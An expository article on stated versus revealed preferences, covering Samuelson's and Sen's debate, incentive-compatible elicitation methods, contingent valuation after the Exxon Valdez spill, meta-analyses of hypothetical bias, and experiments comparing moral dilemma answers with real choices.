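# Stated and revealed preferences, and the Bayesian Truth Serum

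## Stated preferences, revealed preferences and honest reporting

In economics and psychology, a stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from their choices. A man who tells an interviewer that he would pay 50 dollars a year to protect a wetland has stated a preference. If a conservation group then asks him for the money and he declines, his refusal suggests that he prefers to keep it. Governments use stated preferences when they survey residents to put a value on clean air, as do psychologists when they ask people what they would do in a moral dilemma. Social media companies use revealed preferences when they rank posts by what users click. The choice between the two matters because they often disagree, and there is no general rule for which to believe.

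Some methods try to make what people say more reliable by paying them for honest answers, even when nobody can check those answers. The best known is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Economists already had ways to reward honesty when a sale or a later event could determine the payment. Prelec's method is for cases with neither.

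A third kind of preference is what the person would want on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison (this person ranks X above Y) and takes the idea of "ideally considered preferences" from the philosopher Richard Arneson. These are the preferences someone would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors in reasoning. A smoker may tell her doctor that she wants to quit, then buy a packet on the way home. Her ideally considered preference could be to quit or to go on smoking, and neither her remark nor her purchase settles which. According to the entry, there is no easy way to work out such preferences from the ones a person actually has.

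### Samuelson's test and Sen's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 because he was impatient with the idea of utility. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (Samuelson, 1970), he recalled economists who insisted that people act to maximise their utility. Asked what utility was, they could only answer that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Without the idle word, Samuelson remarked, the theory reduces to "people do what they do". He wanted a version that observation could refute, and found that a person's choices on just two shopping trips could do so.

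A shopper is choosing between two bundles of groceries. Bundle A is four apples and one loaf of bread, and bundle B is one apple and three loaves. In the first week, apples and loaves cost 1 dollar each, so A costs 5 dollars and B costs 4. She buys A. Because she could have bought B for less, economists say that she has revealed a preference for A over B. In the second week, apples still cost 1 dollar but loaves cost 2, so A costs 6 dollars and B costs 7. This time she buys B, although A is cheaper. If she always buys the best bundle she can afford, no fixed ranking of the two can explain both purchases. If apples had gone up to 2 dollars instead and bread had stayed at 1, A would have cost 9 dollars and B 5. A shopper with 5 dollars to spend could have bought B that week without contradicting her earlier choice, because she couldn't afford A.

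Samuelson's general condition compares costs in the same way. Each week has a ratio, which is the cost of the bundle she left divided by the cost of the bundle she bought, at that week's prices. If both ratios are below one, as in the inconsistent case (4/5 and 6/7), the shopper is not maximising anything stable. The rule against this pattern is one form of the weak axiom of revealed preference. Samuelson suspected that a similar rule for longer chains of choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) would close the remaining gaps in the theory, but could not prove it. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, using what is now called the strong axiom. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that any finite record of purchases that satisfies a slightly looser axiom fits some utility function.

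This is a real achievement, but the test shows only that a shopper's choices fit some utility function. A consistent shopper may be pursuing pleasure, following her doctor's orders or buying what her mother bought. The test also assumes that her tastes stayed the same between the two weeks, so she may fail it because they changed. Samuelson originally wanted to go further and define preference by choice, with no reference to a mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not adopted that definition, and Samuelson may have changed his own mind about it. They mostly use the approach to derive rankings from observed choices and to check whether the axioms hold.

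Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made the most persistent objection to inferring people's values from their choices. In one of his examples, a dinner guest sees a single apple left in a fruit basket and takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Her choices look inconsistent, because adding an orange she does not want makes her switch from nothing to the apple. They make sense once we know that she likes apples but does not like to take the last piece of fruit. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

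Choices also depend on beliefs, which makes it harder to infer preferences from them. In another example from the encyclopedia, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea, but on the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor hurries home. He likes tea as much as before, but he has learned something about his friend from the offer of cocaine. Larger decisions depend even more on beliefs. A student's choice of university course reflects both what the student values and what they think the course will lead to, and we can't separate the two from the choice alone.

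Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools" distinguishes sympathy from commitment, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012). If learning that others are being tortured makes someone sick, her concern is sympathy, and acting on it also relieves her own distress. If she feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her concern is commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose what leaves her worse off. Another passage, quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), contains the complaint behind the essay's title, which is that economists give each person one preference ordering and expect it to describe that person's interests, welfare, idea of what ought to happen and actual behaviour, all at once. Sen wrote that someone with no use for those distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

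Habit and pressure of circumstance also make it harder to infer preferences from choices. People's tastes in food depend partly on what they are used to eating, so consistent purchases may reflect little more than upbringing. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people often have to choose before they have finished making up their minds. If a family has to find a nursing home by Friday, for example, its choice probably doesn't reflect a settled ranking of nursing homes.

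Sen argued that people whose options are limited by oppressive arrangements, such as an unequal household, may come to want only what those arrangements allow. A critic writing for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, considers this view dangerously paternalistic because someone else must then decide which wants to discount. That worry is fair, but it doesn't make a person's choices better evidence of what she values.

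Defenders of revealed preference have a better reply, which Hédoin (2016) examined in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*. Some economists and philosophers argue that Sen's points don't harm the modern theory, because it never denied that people have motives. On their reading, the theory describes patterns in choice and leaves the causes to others. This seems a reasonable defence of economics, since someone forecasting apple sales can ignore the guest's manners. But on this reading, choices alone don't show what people value. Anyone who wants to know that still has to find out why people behaved as they did, and the obvious way is to ask them.

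### How answers and choices go wrong

Asking people what they prefer has its own problems, which are too different for a single remedy. The simplest is that most survey answers don't commit people to anything. The man in the wetland example doesn't have to pay the 50 dollars he names, so he has no reason to think about what else the money would buy. Economists call the difference between such answers and choices with real consequences hypothetical bias.

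Respondents also tend to give answers that others will approve of, which is called social desirability bias. It leads them to understate their drug use and overstate their charitable giving. Men tend to overstate their number of past sexual partners and women tend to understate it, so a researcher cannot fix the averages by applying the same correction to everyone. Anonymity removes a reason to lie, and people admit more on anonymous questionnaires than they do to an interviewer, but it doesn't give them a reason to think hard about the question.

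Strategic misreporting is a different problem, because the strategic respondent takes the survey seriously. Suppose a city asks residents what a new park is worth to them. A resident who wants the park and expects the city to pay for it out of general funds does best to name an enormous figure. If he expects the city to bill him for whatever he names, he does best to name a small figure and hope that his neighbours name larger ones. Raising the stakes does not fix this and may well make it worse, because the incentive to misreport comes from how the consequences depend on the answer.

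Carelessness is easy to explain, because a respondent paid a flat fee per questionnaire earns most per hour by not reading the questions. Self-deception is harder to deal with. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus published a questionnaire in 1991 that separates impression management, where people inflate their self-descriptions for an audience, from self-deceptive enhancement, where they believe the inflated description. A reward for honesty might lead people who are managing impressions to answer more truthfully. It can't do the same for people who already report what they believe, or who had no preference until they were asked and formed one on the spot.

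Choices can also misrepresent preferences, even when the chooser has every reason to care. People make mistakes, such as ticking the wrong box on a pension form, and act on impulses they later regret. They also act on false beliefs. A patient may buy a useless remedy because she wants to get well and thinks it works, but the receipt would look the same if she simply liked the taste. Choices also depend on the available options. A man who takes a night shift may hate working nights but have had no offer of a day shift. An observer can see that a customer chose an orange but seldom knows what alternatives she considered.

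Some economists try to avoid this by using "latent" preferences, the ones a person would act on if she made no mistakes and had no lapses of will. These are worth knowing, but using them brings back Arneson's problem, because nobody observes the choices of a perfectly rational version of the patient.

Some preferences never lead to a choice. The encyclopedia's examples include wanting to win a particular prize in a lottery, where one can buy the ticket but cannot pick the result. Most people's opinions on public and moral questions are like this, because most people will never have the deciding say on capital punishment or the survival of a species. What people say when asked is then nearly all the evidence there is about their preferences. A researcher can treat their answers as another kind of behaviour, or as reports from the only people who can introspect on those preferences. Either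 way, it would help if respondents had a reason to be truthful.

### Making the truth the best bid

A procedure is incentive-compatible if a respondent does best, in expectation, by answering truthfully. The standard example for prices comes from a 1964 paper by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak. In a common version of their procedure, the experimenter shows a participant an object and asks her to bid the most she would pay for it. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If her bid is above that price, she buys the object at the random price rather than at her bid. If her bid is below it, she buys nothing.

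Suppose the object is a mug worth exactly 6 dollars to her, and the price can fall anywhere between 0 and 10 dollars. The table shows what she gains or loses at four possible prices, with the mug counted as 6 dollars.

| Price that comes up | She bids 4 | She bids 6 | She bids 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dollars | gains 3 | gains 3 | gains 3 |
| 5 dollars | no sale | gains 1 | gains 1 |
| 7 dollars | no sale | no sale | loses 1 |
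| 9 dollars | no sale | no sale | no sale |

A bid of 4 differs from her honest bid of 6 only when the price lands between 4 and 6, in which case she misses a mug she would have been glad to buy. A bid of 8 differs only when the price lands between 6 and 8, in which case she pays more than the mug is worth to her. At every other price, all three bids have the same result. So a false bid can hurt her but never help her. This is because her bid decides whether she buys but not the price she pays. If she paid the price she named, as in an ordinary sale, she would have good reason to start low.

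If all prices from 0 to 10 dollars are equally likely, a bid of *b* earns her an average of (6*b* − *b*²/2)/10 dollars. The average gain is highest for the honest bid of 6, at 1.80, but it falls slowly on either side. A bid of 4 or 8 still earns 1.60, so being wrong by a third of the mug's value costs her 20 cents on average. Even though honesty provably earns the most, a tired participant might reasonably decide that 20 cents is not worth the thought, and one who has not understood the rules may bid low out of habit, as she would at a market stall.

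The procedure also measures nothing beyond willingness to pay. If she wants the mug on a whim and will regret it tomorrow, an honest bid still accurately measures what she is willing to pay today.

### Making the truth the best forecast

A scoring rule can reward a forecaster without a sale, by comparing her forecast with the outcome. Suppose she privately thinks that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent. An obvious scheme, paying her in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happens, would reward her for exaggerating. On a scale from 0 to 1, an honest report of 70 per cent earns 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry, so she expects to earn 0.58 on average. If she claimed to be certain of rain, she would expect to earn 0.70.

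The logarithmic scoring rule removes the temptation. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Probabilities are at most one, so the score is never above zero, but whoever runs the scheme can add a fixed sum to make the payments positive. If she reports her real belief of 70 per cent, she scores ln 0.7, about −0.36, when it rains, and ln 0.3, about −1.20, when it does not. Her average score, weighted by that belief, is 0.7 × (−0.36) + 0.3 × (−1.20), or about −0.61. If she exaggerates to 90 per cent, she does a little better on wet days (−0.11) and much worse on dry ones (−2.30), for an average of about −0.76. Hedging at 50 per cent gives −0.69 in either case, so the honest report has the highest average of the three.

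The result does not depend on these numbers. If she believes the probability is *q* and reports *x*, her expected score is *q* ln *x* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *x*). Raising *x* slightly increases the first term at the rate *q*/*x* and decreases the second at the rate (1 − *q*)/(1 − *x*), and the two rates balance only when *x* equals *q*. Under this rule, a forecaster who declares rain impossible scores minus infinity if it rains, so in practice organisers have to limit the reports they accept or the penalties they impose.

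Both procedures rely on something outside the respondent, either whether the mug changes hands or whether it rains tomorrow. Questions such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, or whether the respondent is satisfied with her marriage, offer nothing similar. The experimenter has nothing to sell her at a random price, and no later event will show that her answer was wrong. A flat fee pays her the same whether or not she answers honestly, and a bonus for one particular answer encourages her to give that answer whatever she thinks. If the bonus is for agreeing with the majority, a respondent who knows that her opinion is unusual would earn more by hiding it.

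## What people say they would pay for public goods, and what they pay

Economists met this problem early, because nobody can buy a public good for herself alone. An experimenter can sell one participant a mug at a random price, but can't sell one resident a clean river and leave the neighbours with a dirty one. Part of the value of public goods also doesn't show up in anyone's spending. If oil kills the fish in a bay, the fishing fleet's loss shows up in its catch and the hotels' loss in their bookings. But a woman in Ohio who will never see the bay may still care what happens to it, and her purchases won't show that. Economists call the value she places on the bay passive-use value.

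Contingent valuation is an attempt to measure by survey what a public good is worth to people. An interviewer might describe a programme to protect a bay, explain how households would pay for it, and ask what it is worth to the respondent. The question can be open-ended ("What is the most you would pay?") or name a price and ask for a yes or no. An average answer of only 20 dollars comes to 2 billion dollars across 100 million American households.

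### The Exxon Valdez and the 1993 panel

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez left the shipping lanes to avoid icebergs, struck a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. That year a federal court ruled that public authorities could claim compensation for lost passive-use value. Alaska was preparing to sue and commissioned the survey that Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*.

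Interviewers questioned 1,043 people across the United States, spending nearly half of a 40-minute interview on the spill's damage and on a plan for escort ships that would prevent another. Each respondent then voted for or against the plan at one randomly assigned price, charged as a one-off tax. Support was 67 per cent at 10 dollars, 52 per cent at 30, 51 per cent at 60 and 34 per cent at 120. From these votes and some follow-up questions, the researchers estimated that households would pay a median of 30 dollars and an average of 97.

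The average is much less certain than the median, because a third of the respondents still said yes at 120 dollars and the survey gives little information about how much more they would have paid. Assigning each household the lowest amount that fits its answers gives an average of about 54 dollars. Fitting a smooth curve to the same answers gives 97 dollars, and a version that lets a fifth of households place no value on the plan gives 79. To be cautious, the researchers used the median and multiplied it by the number of English-speaking households, which gave 2.8 billion dollars. Exxon later settled the state and federal lawsuits for 1 billion dollars, in addition to the 2 billion or more it spent on response and restoration.

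Exxon had meanwhile sponsored a volume of papers attacking the method. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for future oil spill claims, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could be trusted. The panel gave a qualified yes in its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993).

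The panel was troubled most by a survey about migratory birds dying in oil-filled ponds. On average, respondents said they would pay as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. The survey had told them that 2,000 birds were much less than 1 per cent of the population and 200,000 about 2 per cent, so some of them may have seen little difference. Critics had a more damaging explanation, that respondents were paying for the "warm glow" of having done something good, which doesn't depend on the number of birds. But Carson and colleagues point out that in the Alaska survey, people who expected a future spill to do more damage than the Exxon Valdez were willing to pay more to prevent it. That is weaker evidence than the bird experiment, because the people who care most about the coast may also expect the worst damage.

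The panel also looked at the few studies that compared answers with real payments. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether they would contribute money to keep water flowing in two rivers, and asked a similar group for the money itself. The hypothetical question exaggerated giving mostly because more people said yes to it. Those who did offered about as much as real donors gave.

Arrow and colleagues concluded that surveys tend to overstate what people would pay and that no mechanical correction seemed possible. But they thought a careful survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process". In their view, a careful survey included in-person interviews, reminders of what else the money could buy, and a vote on a specific tax instead of an open-ended question. They advised researchers to choose the option that lowers the estimate when a design choice was unclear. The Alaska team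 had already done most of this.

### How large the gap is

If surveys overstate what people would pay, a natural correction is to estimate the ratio of stated to actual payments and divide by it. Several teams have pooled studies that measured both hypothetical and actual payments, including the economists John List and Craig Gallet in 2001. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covered much of the same literature with stricter rules. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) used a larger set of studies, and *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) excluded public goods.

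| Review | Evidence | Stated value divided by actual value, on average |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | 2.60 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | 2.11 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies of consumer goods, 115 comparisons | 1.21 |

A few very high ratios pulled these averages up. Among the 83 comparisons in Murphy and colleagues, the ratio ranged from 0.76 to 25.08. The median was 1.35 there and 1.41 in Atozou and colleagues, so in a typical study people overstated what they would pay by roughly 35 to 40 percent.

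To see how this happens, suppose nine studies find ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 12. The median is 1.3 and the mean is about 2.6. Without the last study, the mean falls to 1.4 but the median only to 1.25. A reviewer could truthfully report from the same nine studies that people overstate by a factor of 2.6 or 1.3. The method of averaging matters too. Kanya and colleagues (2019), in another review of such comparisons, report a simple average of 3.2 but a pooled estimate of 1.79 from a statistical model.

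The reviews also disagree because they include different studies. List and Gallet included studies that asked what payment people would accept to give something up, as well as studies that asked what they would pay to get it. Murphy and colleagues checked this work and found that two observations from a single study had ratios at least 17 times the average of the other willingness-to-accept observations. That study had also used an auction for the real payments and an open-ended question for the hypothetical ones, so the ratio mixed the effect of real money with the effect of a different procedure. Murphy and colleagues kept only studies that measured willingness to pay, in money, and used the same procedure for real and hypothetical payments, which left 28 of the 59 studies they had found. Atozou and colleagues included studies with different procedures and tried to adjust for the difference.

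The gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay also tends to grow with the amount. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, a stated value of 10 dollars needed no correction, but 21.50 dollars had to be divided by 1.5 and 32.50 dollars by 2. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found larger gaps for more valuable products. In their study, indirect methods, which infer a price from choices among products, produced larger overstatements than asking people directly, contrary to what many marketing researchers had assumed.

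Studies disagree about most other causes of the gap. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), which drew on 131 studies after a search through more than 500 articles, found a larger gap for public goods than for private ones. Another large review, by Foster and Burrows, found the reverse. More studies may not settle the matter, because researchers tend to use auctions for private goods and votes for public ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the type of good from the effect of the method.

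All this supports the panel's doubts about mechanical correction. NOAA has divided stated amounts by two, which would turn a stated 50 dollars into 25. In the invented study with a ratio of 12, the true figure would be about 4 dollars, and in the study with a ratio of 0.9 it would be about 56. Someone running a new survey on passive-use value doesn't know which of these studies their survey resembles.

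Even a ratio of one would not prove that survey answers match what people do with real money. Suppose half the participants see a photograph before deciding how much to give to a cause. With real money, they give 12 dollars if they see it and 8 if they don't. With imaginary money, they give 10 either way. The average is 10 in both settings, but the hypothetical version shows no effect of the photograph. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) makes this point against recent studies that found no average difference between real and hypothetical stakes, a finding some economists might take as a reason to stop paying participants.

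### Whether the real payment is the truth

Each of these ratios treats the actual payment as the correct answer. Murphy and colleagues state this as an assumption. Richard Carson, one of the economists behind the Alaska survey, and his colleague Theodore Groves think the assumption is often false. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011), they argue that "hypothetical bias" is ill-defined because it lumps together questions with quite different incentives.

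Carson and Groves call a question consequential if the respondent believes that her answer has some chance of influencing a decision she cares about. She then has a reason to prefer one answer to another, and an economist can work out which one serves her best, though it may not be the truthful one. If she believes that nothing depends on her answer, every answer serves her equally well and economic theory predicts nothing. Most laboratory tests of hypothetical bias compare people who know that their answers don't matter with people who pay real money. Carson and Groves call such tests "completely useless" for judging a survey that respondents expect a government to act on.

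Their best example is the voluntary donation. Suppose protecting a wetland is worth 40 dollars to a woman, and a charity asks in a survey whether she would give 50. If a yes makes the charity more likely to launch an appeal, she should say yes, since she can decide later what to give. When the appeal comes, she has reason to give little and let others pay, so she gives 5. A reviewer would record a ratio of 10 between her stated and actual donations, although her survey answer was too high by a quarter and her donation too low by seven-eighths. Something similar happens with new consumer products, where a yes helps put the product on the shelf at no cost to the person who says it.

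This argument seems right about donations, so studies of donations are poor evidence for correcting surveys about taxes. It is less convincing for questions without consequences. If respondents had no reason to prefer one answer over another, they should err in both directions, but in a literature survey that Murphy and colleagues cite, people overstated what they would pay in 34 of 39 comparisons. Something other than strategy raises the answers, perhaps the warm glow or a wish to please the interviewer, and there is no reason to think this effect disappears when a survey might influence policy.

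Carson and Groves also point to cases where surveys do well. Polls shortly before an election or referendum usually predict the vote. Contingent valuation estimates are also close to, and on average slightly below, those that economists derive from people's behaviour, such as their spending on travel to a park. Both results are encouraging, but the second check works only for goods that people use, because someone who values a bay but never visits it spends nothing on travelling there.

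### One vote at one price

An open-ended question lets a strategic respondent overstate or understate a good's value, like the resident who wanted a park. The NOAA panel noticed that taking the question seriously makes overstatement worse, because a thoughtful respondent is more likely to see that they can make a point by naming a large figure they won't have to pay. Open-ended questions are also unfamiliar, since few people have ever had to put a price on something like a bay.

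A single yes-or-no vote on one programme at a fixed price gives her much less room for manipulation. Suppose the programme is worth *v* dollars to her and would cost her *c* dollars in tax, and her yes vote raises the chance of adoption by a small amount *e*. Her expected gain from voting yes is then *e* × (*v* − *c*). If *v* is 40, she should vote yes when *c* is 30, because the gain is positive, and no when *c* is 60, because it is negative. Her best vote is the same for any *e* above zero. As with a bid for the mug, her answer can affect whether she gets the good but not what she pays for it.

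The format fails if the respondent thinks the survey is pointless, because *e* is then zero and both answers are equally good for her. She has no strategic reason to tell the truth, which the panel missed when it argued that people have no strategic reason to lie in a vote they know to be hypothetical. The format also fails if payment is voluntary, because she can refuse to pay later, so a yes costs her nothing even when *c* is 60. The government must therefore be able to compel payment.

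The Alaska interviewers also asked a follow-up question, with a higher price for people who had voted yes and a lower one for people who had voted no. This reduced the statistical uncertainty, but Carson and colleagues acknowledge that the second answer is not generally incentive-compatible and tends to bias the estimate downwards. Someone who has just accepted 30 dollars and then hears 60 may suspect that the government could do the job for 30. Respondents may also take the first price as a hint about what the good ought to be worth. *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay* (Burone and Leitner, 2025) studies this problem through an online experiment on health that varied the first price between groups.

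Even when all the conditions hold, the incentive to vote honestly is tiny. If *e* is one in a million, voting honestly on a programme worth 10 dollars more than its price gains the respondent a thousandth of a cent. Even slight pleasure in saying yes to a good cause would outweigh that. The same is true in a real referendum, so a survey may predict the vote very well while both the survey and the vote overstate what voters would give up for the programme.

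The format also yields little information, because a yes at 30 dollars shows only that the respondent values the programme at 30 or more. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) call it the accepted "gold standard", but the 120 data sets they rebuilt from 51 published articles gave messy results. In 22 per cent of the comparisons between two prices, support did not fall as the price rose, probably because samples were small. After they smoothed out these reversals, an average of 23 per cent of respondents still said yes at the highest remaining price, so the estimate depended on guesses about sums that no one had asked about. One standard method produced a negative average value in 18 per cent of the data sets. Twenty-two per cent of the articles used donations, which are voluntary, although the argument for the format requires compulsory payment.

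People who say yes at any price may not be thinking about the price. In *Inferences from stated preference surveys*, Leamer and Lustig (2017) offer statistical models in which some respondents ignore costs and others ignore benefits. (Edward Leamer had sat on the NOAA panel.) If such people are common, incentives are irrelevant, because the proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes a respondent who compares *v* with *c*.

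### Scripts, certainty and belief

Researchers have tried to bring people's answers closer to what they pay by changing what they tell respondents. A cheap talk script warns people, before they answer, that others tend to say yes more often in surveys than when the money is real. Carson and Groves object that a sensible respondent will wonder why those people behave differently. She may suspect that the programme disappointed them or that they plan to dodge the tax. Either suspicion could make her vote no even if the programme is worth just as much to her as before, and the researcher would see a lower figure and count the script as a success. They object less to a milder version that only asks people to think about their own budget.

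Tests of cheap talk have given inconsistent results. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that it works better when the good is public, when respondents are also reminded of their budget, and when the gap between stated and actual payments is large without it. Cheap talk may therefore have failed in some studies because there was little to correct.

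In certainty correction, the interviewer asks people who voted yes how sure they are after the vote, and the researcher counts the unsure ones as no. Suppose 60 people in 100 vote yes, and 40 of them put their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, including 20 who put it at 10. Corrected support is 40 per cent with a cut-off of 8 and 20 per cent with a cut-off of 10. Researchers can choose the cut-off by comparing answers with real payments, but for passive-use value there are usually no payments to compare.

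On average these methods seem to help. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the mean ratio was 1.42 in comparisons that used some correction and 2.52 in those that did not. The two groups come from different studies, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, recommend making at least one correction standard practice in surveys that ask people to choose between options. However, Chopra and Vossler (2024), in *Are we doing more harm than good?*, point out that these techniques are meant for people who think the exercise is imaginary, whereas most respondents already believe their answers have consequences. A script that lowers an already honest answer makes it less accurate.

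Another remedy, the list experiment, deals only with the wish to look good. One group sees three harmless statements and reports how many are true of them, without saying which. A second group sees the same three and a fourth, such as "I would pay 20 dollars for this programme". If the averages are 1.40 and 1.75, about 35 per cent of people would pay, and no one has had to tell an interviewer whether they would. In *Validating List Experiment Estimates Against an Incentive-Compatible Behavioral Measure*, List (2026) reports the first check of such estimates against behaviour with a real incentive to be truthful, and considers the method promising for surveys too short to include the usual corrections.

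Carson and Groves would rather make people believe that the survey matters. *Payment and Policy Consequentiality in Contingent Valuation* (Groothuis, Mohr and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes respondents' belief that the results will influence policy from their belief that they might have to pay the stated price. A respondent who holds only the first belief is in the same position as the woman with the charity survey. Neither belief is easy to create. Zawojska (2019) sums up two studies of whether scripts can do it, concluding "they cannot" from one and "they rather cannot" from the other. Researchers can instead ask respondents what they believe and give more weight to those who hold these beliefs, but people who badly want the programme may be more likely to believe that the survey will bring it about.

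People who believe that the survey matters may still distrust the government that would act on it. Suppose a programme would be worth 50 dollars to a man if it worked, and he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the government will deliver it. He should support it only up to 30 dollars. *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* generalises this: a risk-neutral respondent's stated value is the full value multiplied by the perceived chance of delivery. Researchers often treat such people as protesters and drop them, although their answers are reasonable. About a third of the Alaska respondents doubted that the escort ships would prevent most of the damage, and when Carson and colleagues adjusted for those doubts, the median rose from 30 dollars to 42. A survey average can therefore include both overstated and understated values.

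### Votes cast with other people in mind

A respondent who thinks her vote might set policy also has reason to consider how the policy would affect everyone else. Suppose a programme is worth 20 dollars to her and would cost every household 30. She would lose 10 dollars, so if she considered only herself she should vote no. But she believes her neighbours would benefit, and their gain is worth 15 dollars to her, so she votes yes. The researcher records that she values the programme at 30 dollars or more. Another respondent would pay 30 dollars for his own benefit but votes no because the tax would hurt poorer families, and the researcher records a value below 30.

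Johansson and Kriström (2021) show in *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* that a yes-or-no question can lead pure altruists to overstate or understate what they would pay. Pure altruists care about other people's well-being, including what the tax costs those people. An open-ended question appears to avoid this problem, but it brings back the incentive to misreport.

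How much this matters depends on what the survey is for. A government that wants to know which policy residents would choose can use both answers, because both respondents voted for the outcome they preferred. An economist who adds up private benefits to compare them with the cost would count the neighbours' gain twice, once in their own answers and again in the answer of the respondent who cares about them. Sen's committed person is a harder case. She might vote for the escort ships because she thinks it wrong to let the coast be ruined, while expecting no benefit or satisfaction for herself, and the survey would convert her moral judgement into a sum of money that the programme is worth to her.

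## Moral choices described on paper and made in the laboratory

Psychologists who study moral values usually ask about invented dilemmas. The best known is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the respondent can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Psychologists call it utilitarian or consequentialist to divert the trolley, because that does the least total harm, and deontological to refuse, because that fits a rule against harming an innocent person. Researchers cannot stage this dilemma with real deaths, so for decades they had little except stated answers. Two experiments compared such answers with what people do, using electric shocks in place of deaths.

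### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) told 20 volunteers in Cambridge that they were in a study of economic decisions and gave them 20 pounds each. Each volunteer met another participant, who was secretly working with the researchers, and felt a mild sample shock. In each of 20 rounds, the volunteer could spend up to 1 pound to weaken a shock to the other person. A full pound cancelled the shock, and spending nothing left it at its strongest. After each choice, the volunteer watched a recording, presented as live video, of the other person's hand reacting. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so a volunteer who spent nothing could leave with 200 pounds.

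Another 26 people read a short description of this situation and said what they would do. They said they would keep 1.53 pounds on average, and only 7 per cent said they would keep anything. The volunteers with real money kept 12.52 pounds on average, and every one of them kept something. They therefore put their own interests ahead of protecting the other person more than the readers said they would. Because the two groups were different people, the experiment can't show whether those who gave more generous answers would also have acted more generously.

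The written question also differed from the real task. Volunteers in the real task could split the 20 pounds, but respondents to the written question had to say whether they would spend the money to prevent every shock or keep it. They seem to have given all-or-nothing answers, since if two of the 26 kept everything and the rest kept nothing, the average would be 1.54 pounds, almost exactly the reported figure. The difference in format probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people who wanted to keep 12 of the 20 pounds would be unlikely to agree almost unanimously to give up all of it. Disbelief doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The researchers excluded four people who doubted the shocks were real, and the 15 most convinced still kept 11.75 pounds.

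In a follow-up, the researchers kept the money and the shocks imaginary but made the situation more vivid. One group read a longer description, and another worked through the 20 rounds on a computer. A third group of 15 people also met the other participant and felt the sample shock. The amount people kept rose with each step, and the third group kept about as much as the volunteers with real money. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between those two. Still, the lack of real stakes can't fully explain the generous written answers, because the third group kept more money without real stakes.

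### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, studied a choice in which the participant had nothing to gain. Students at Ghent University first read ten dilemmas and rated how morally appropriate it would be to sacrifice one to save several. A week or two later, 192 of them came one at a time to a laboratory where two cages were wired to a shock machine. One cage held five mice and the other one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds a very painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. A separate group of 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

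Of the students who only imagined the choice, 34 per cent said they would leave the button alone, compared with 16 per cent who left it alone when they actually faced the choice. Real stakes had made people more selfish in Cambridge, but here the students who faced the real choice more often chose the option that does less total harm. Together, these experiments don't support a general rule that people behave worse than they say they would.

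The ratings predicted what students imagined doing with the mice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no link), but their link to the real choice was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.35). Students with stronger psychopathic traits or a greater liking for effortful thought tended to give higher ratings to sacrificing one to save several, but neither trait predicted who pressed the real button. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas has "little predictive value for actual behavior".

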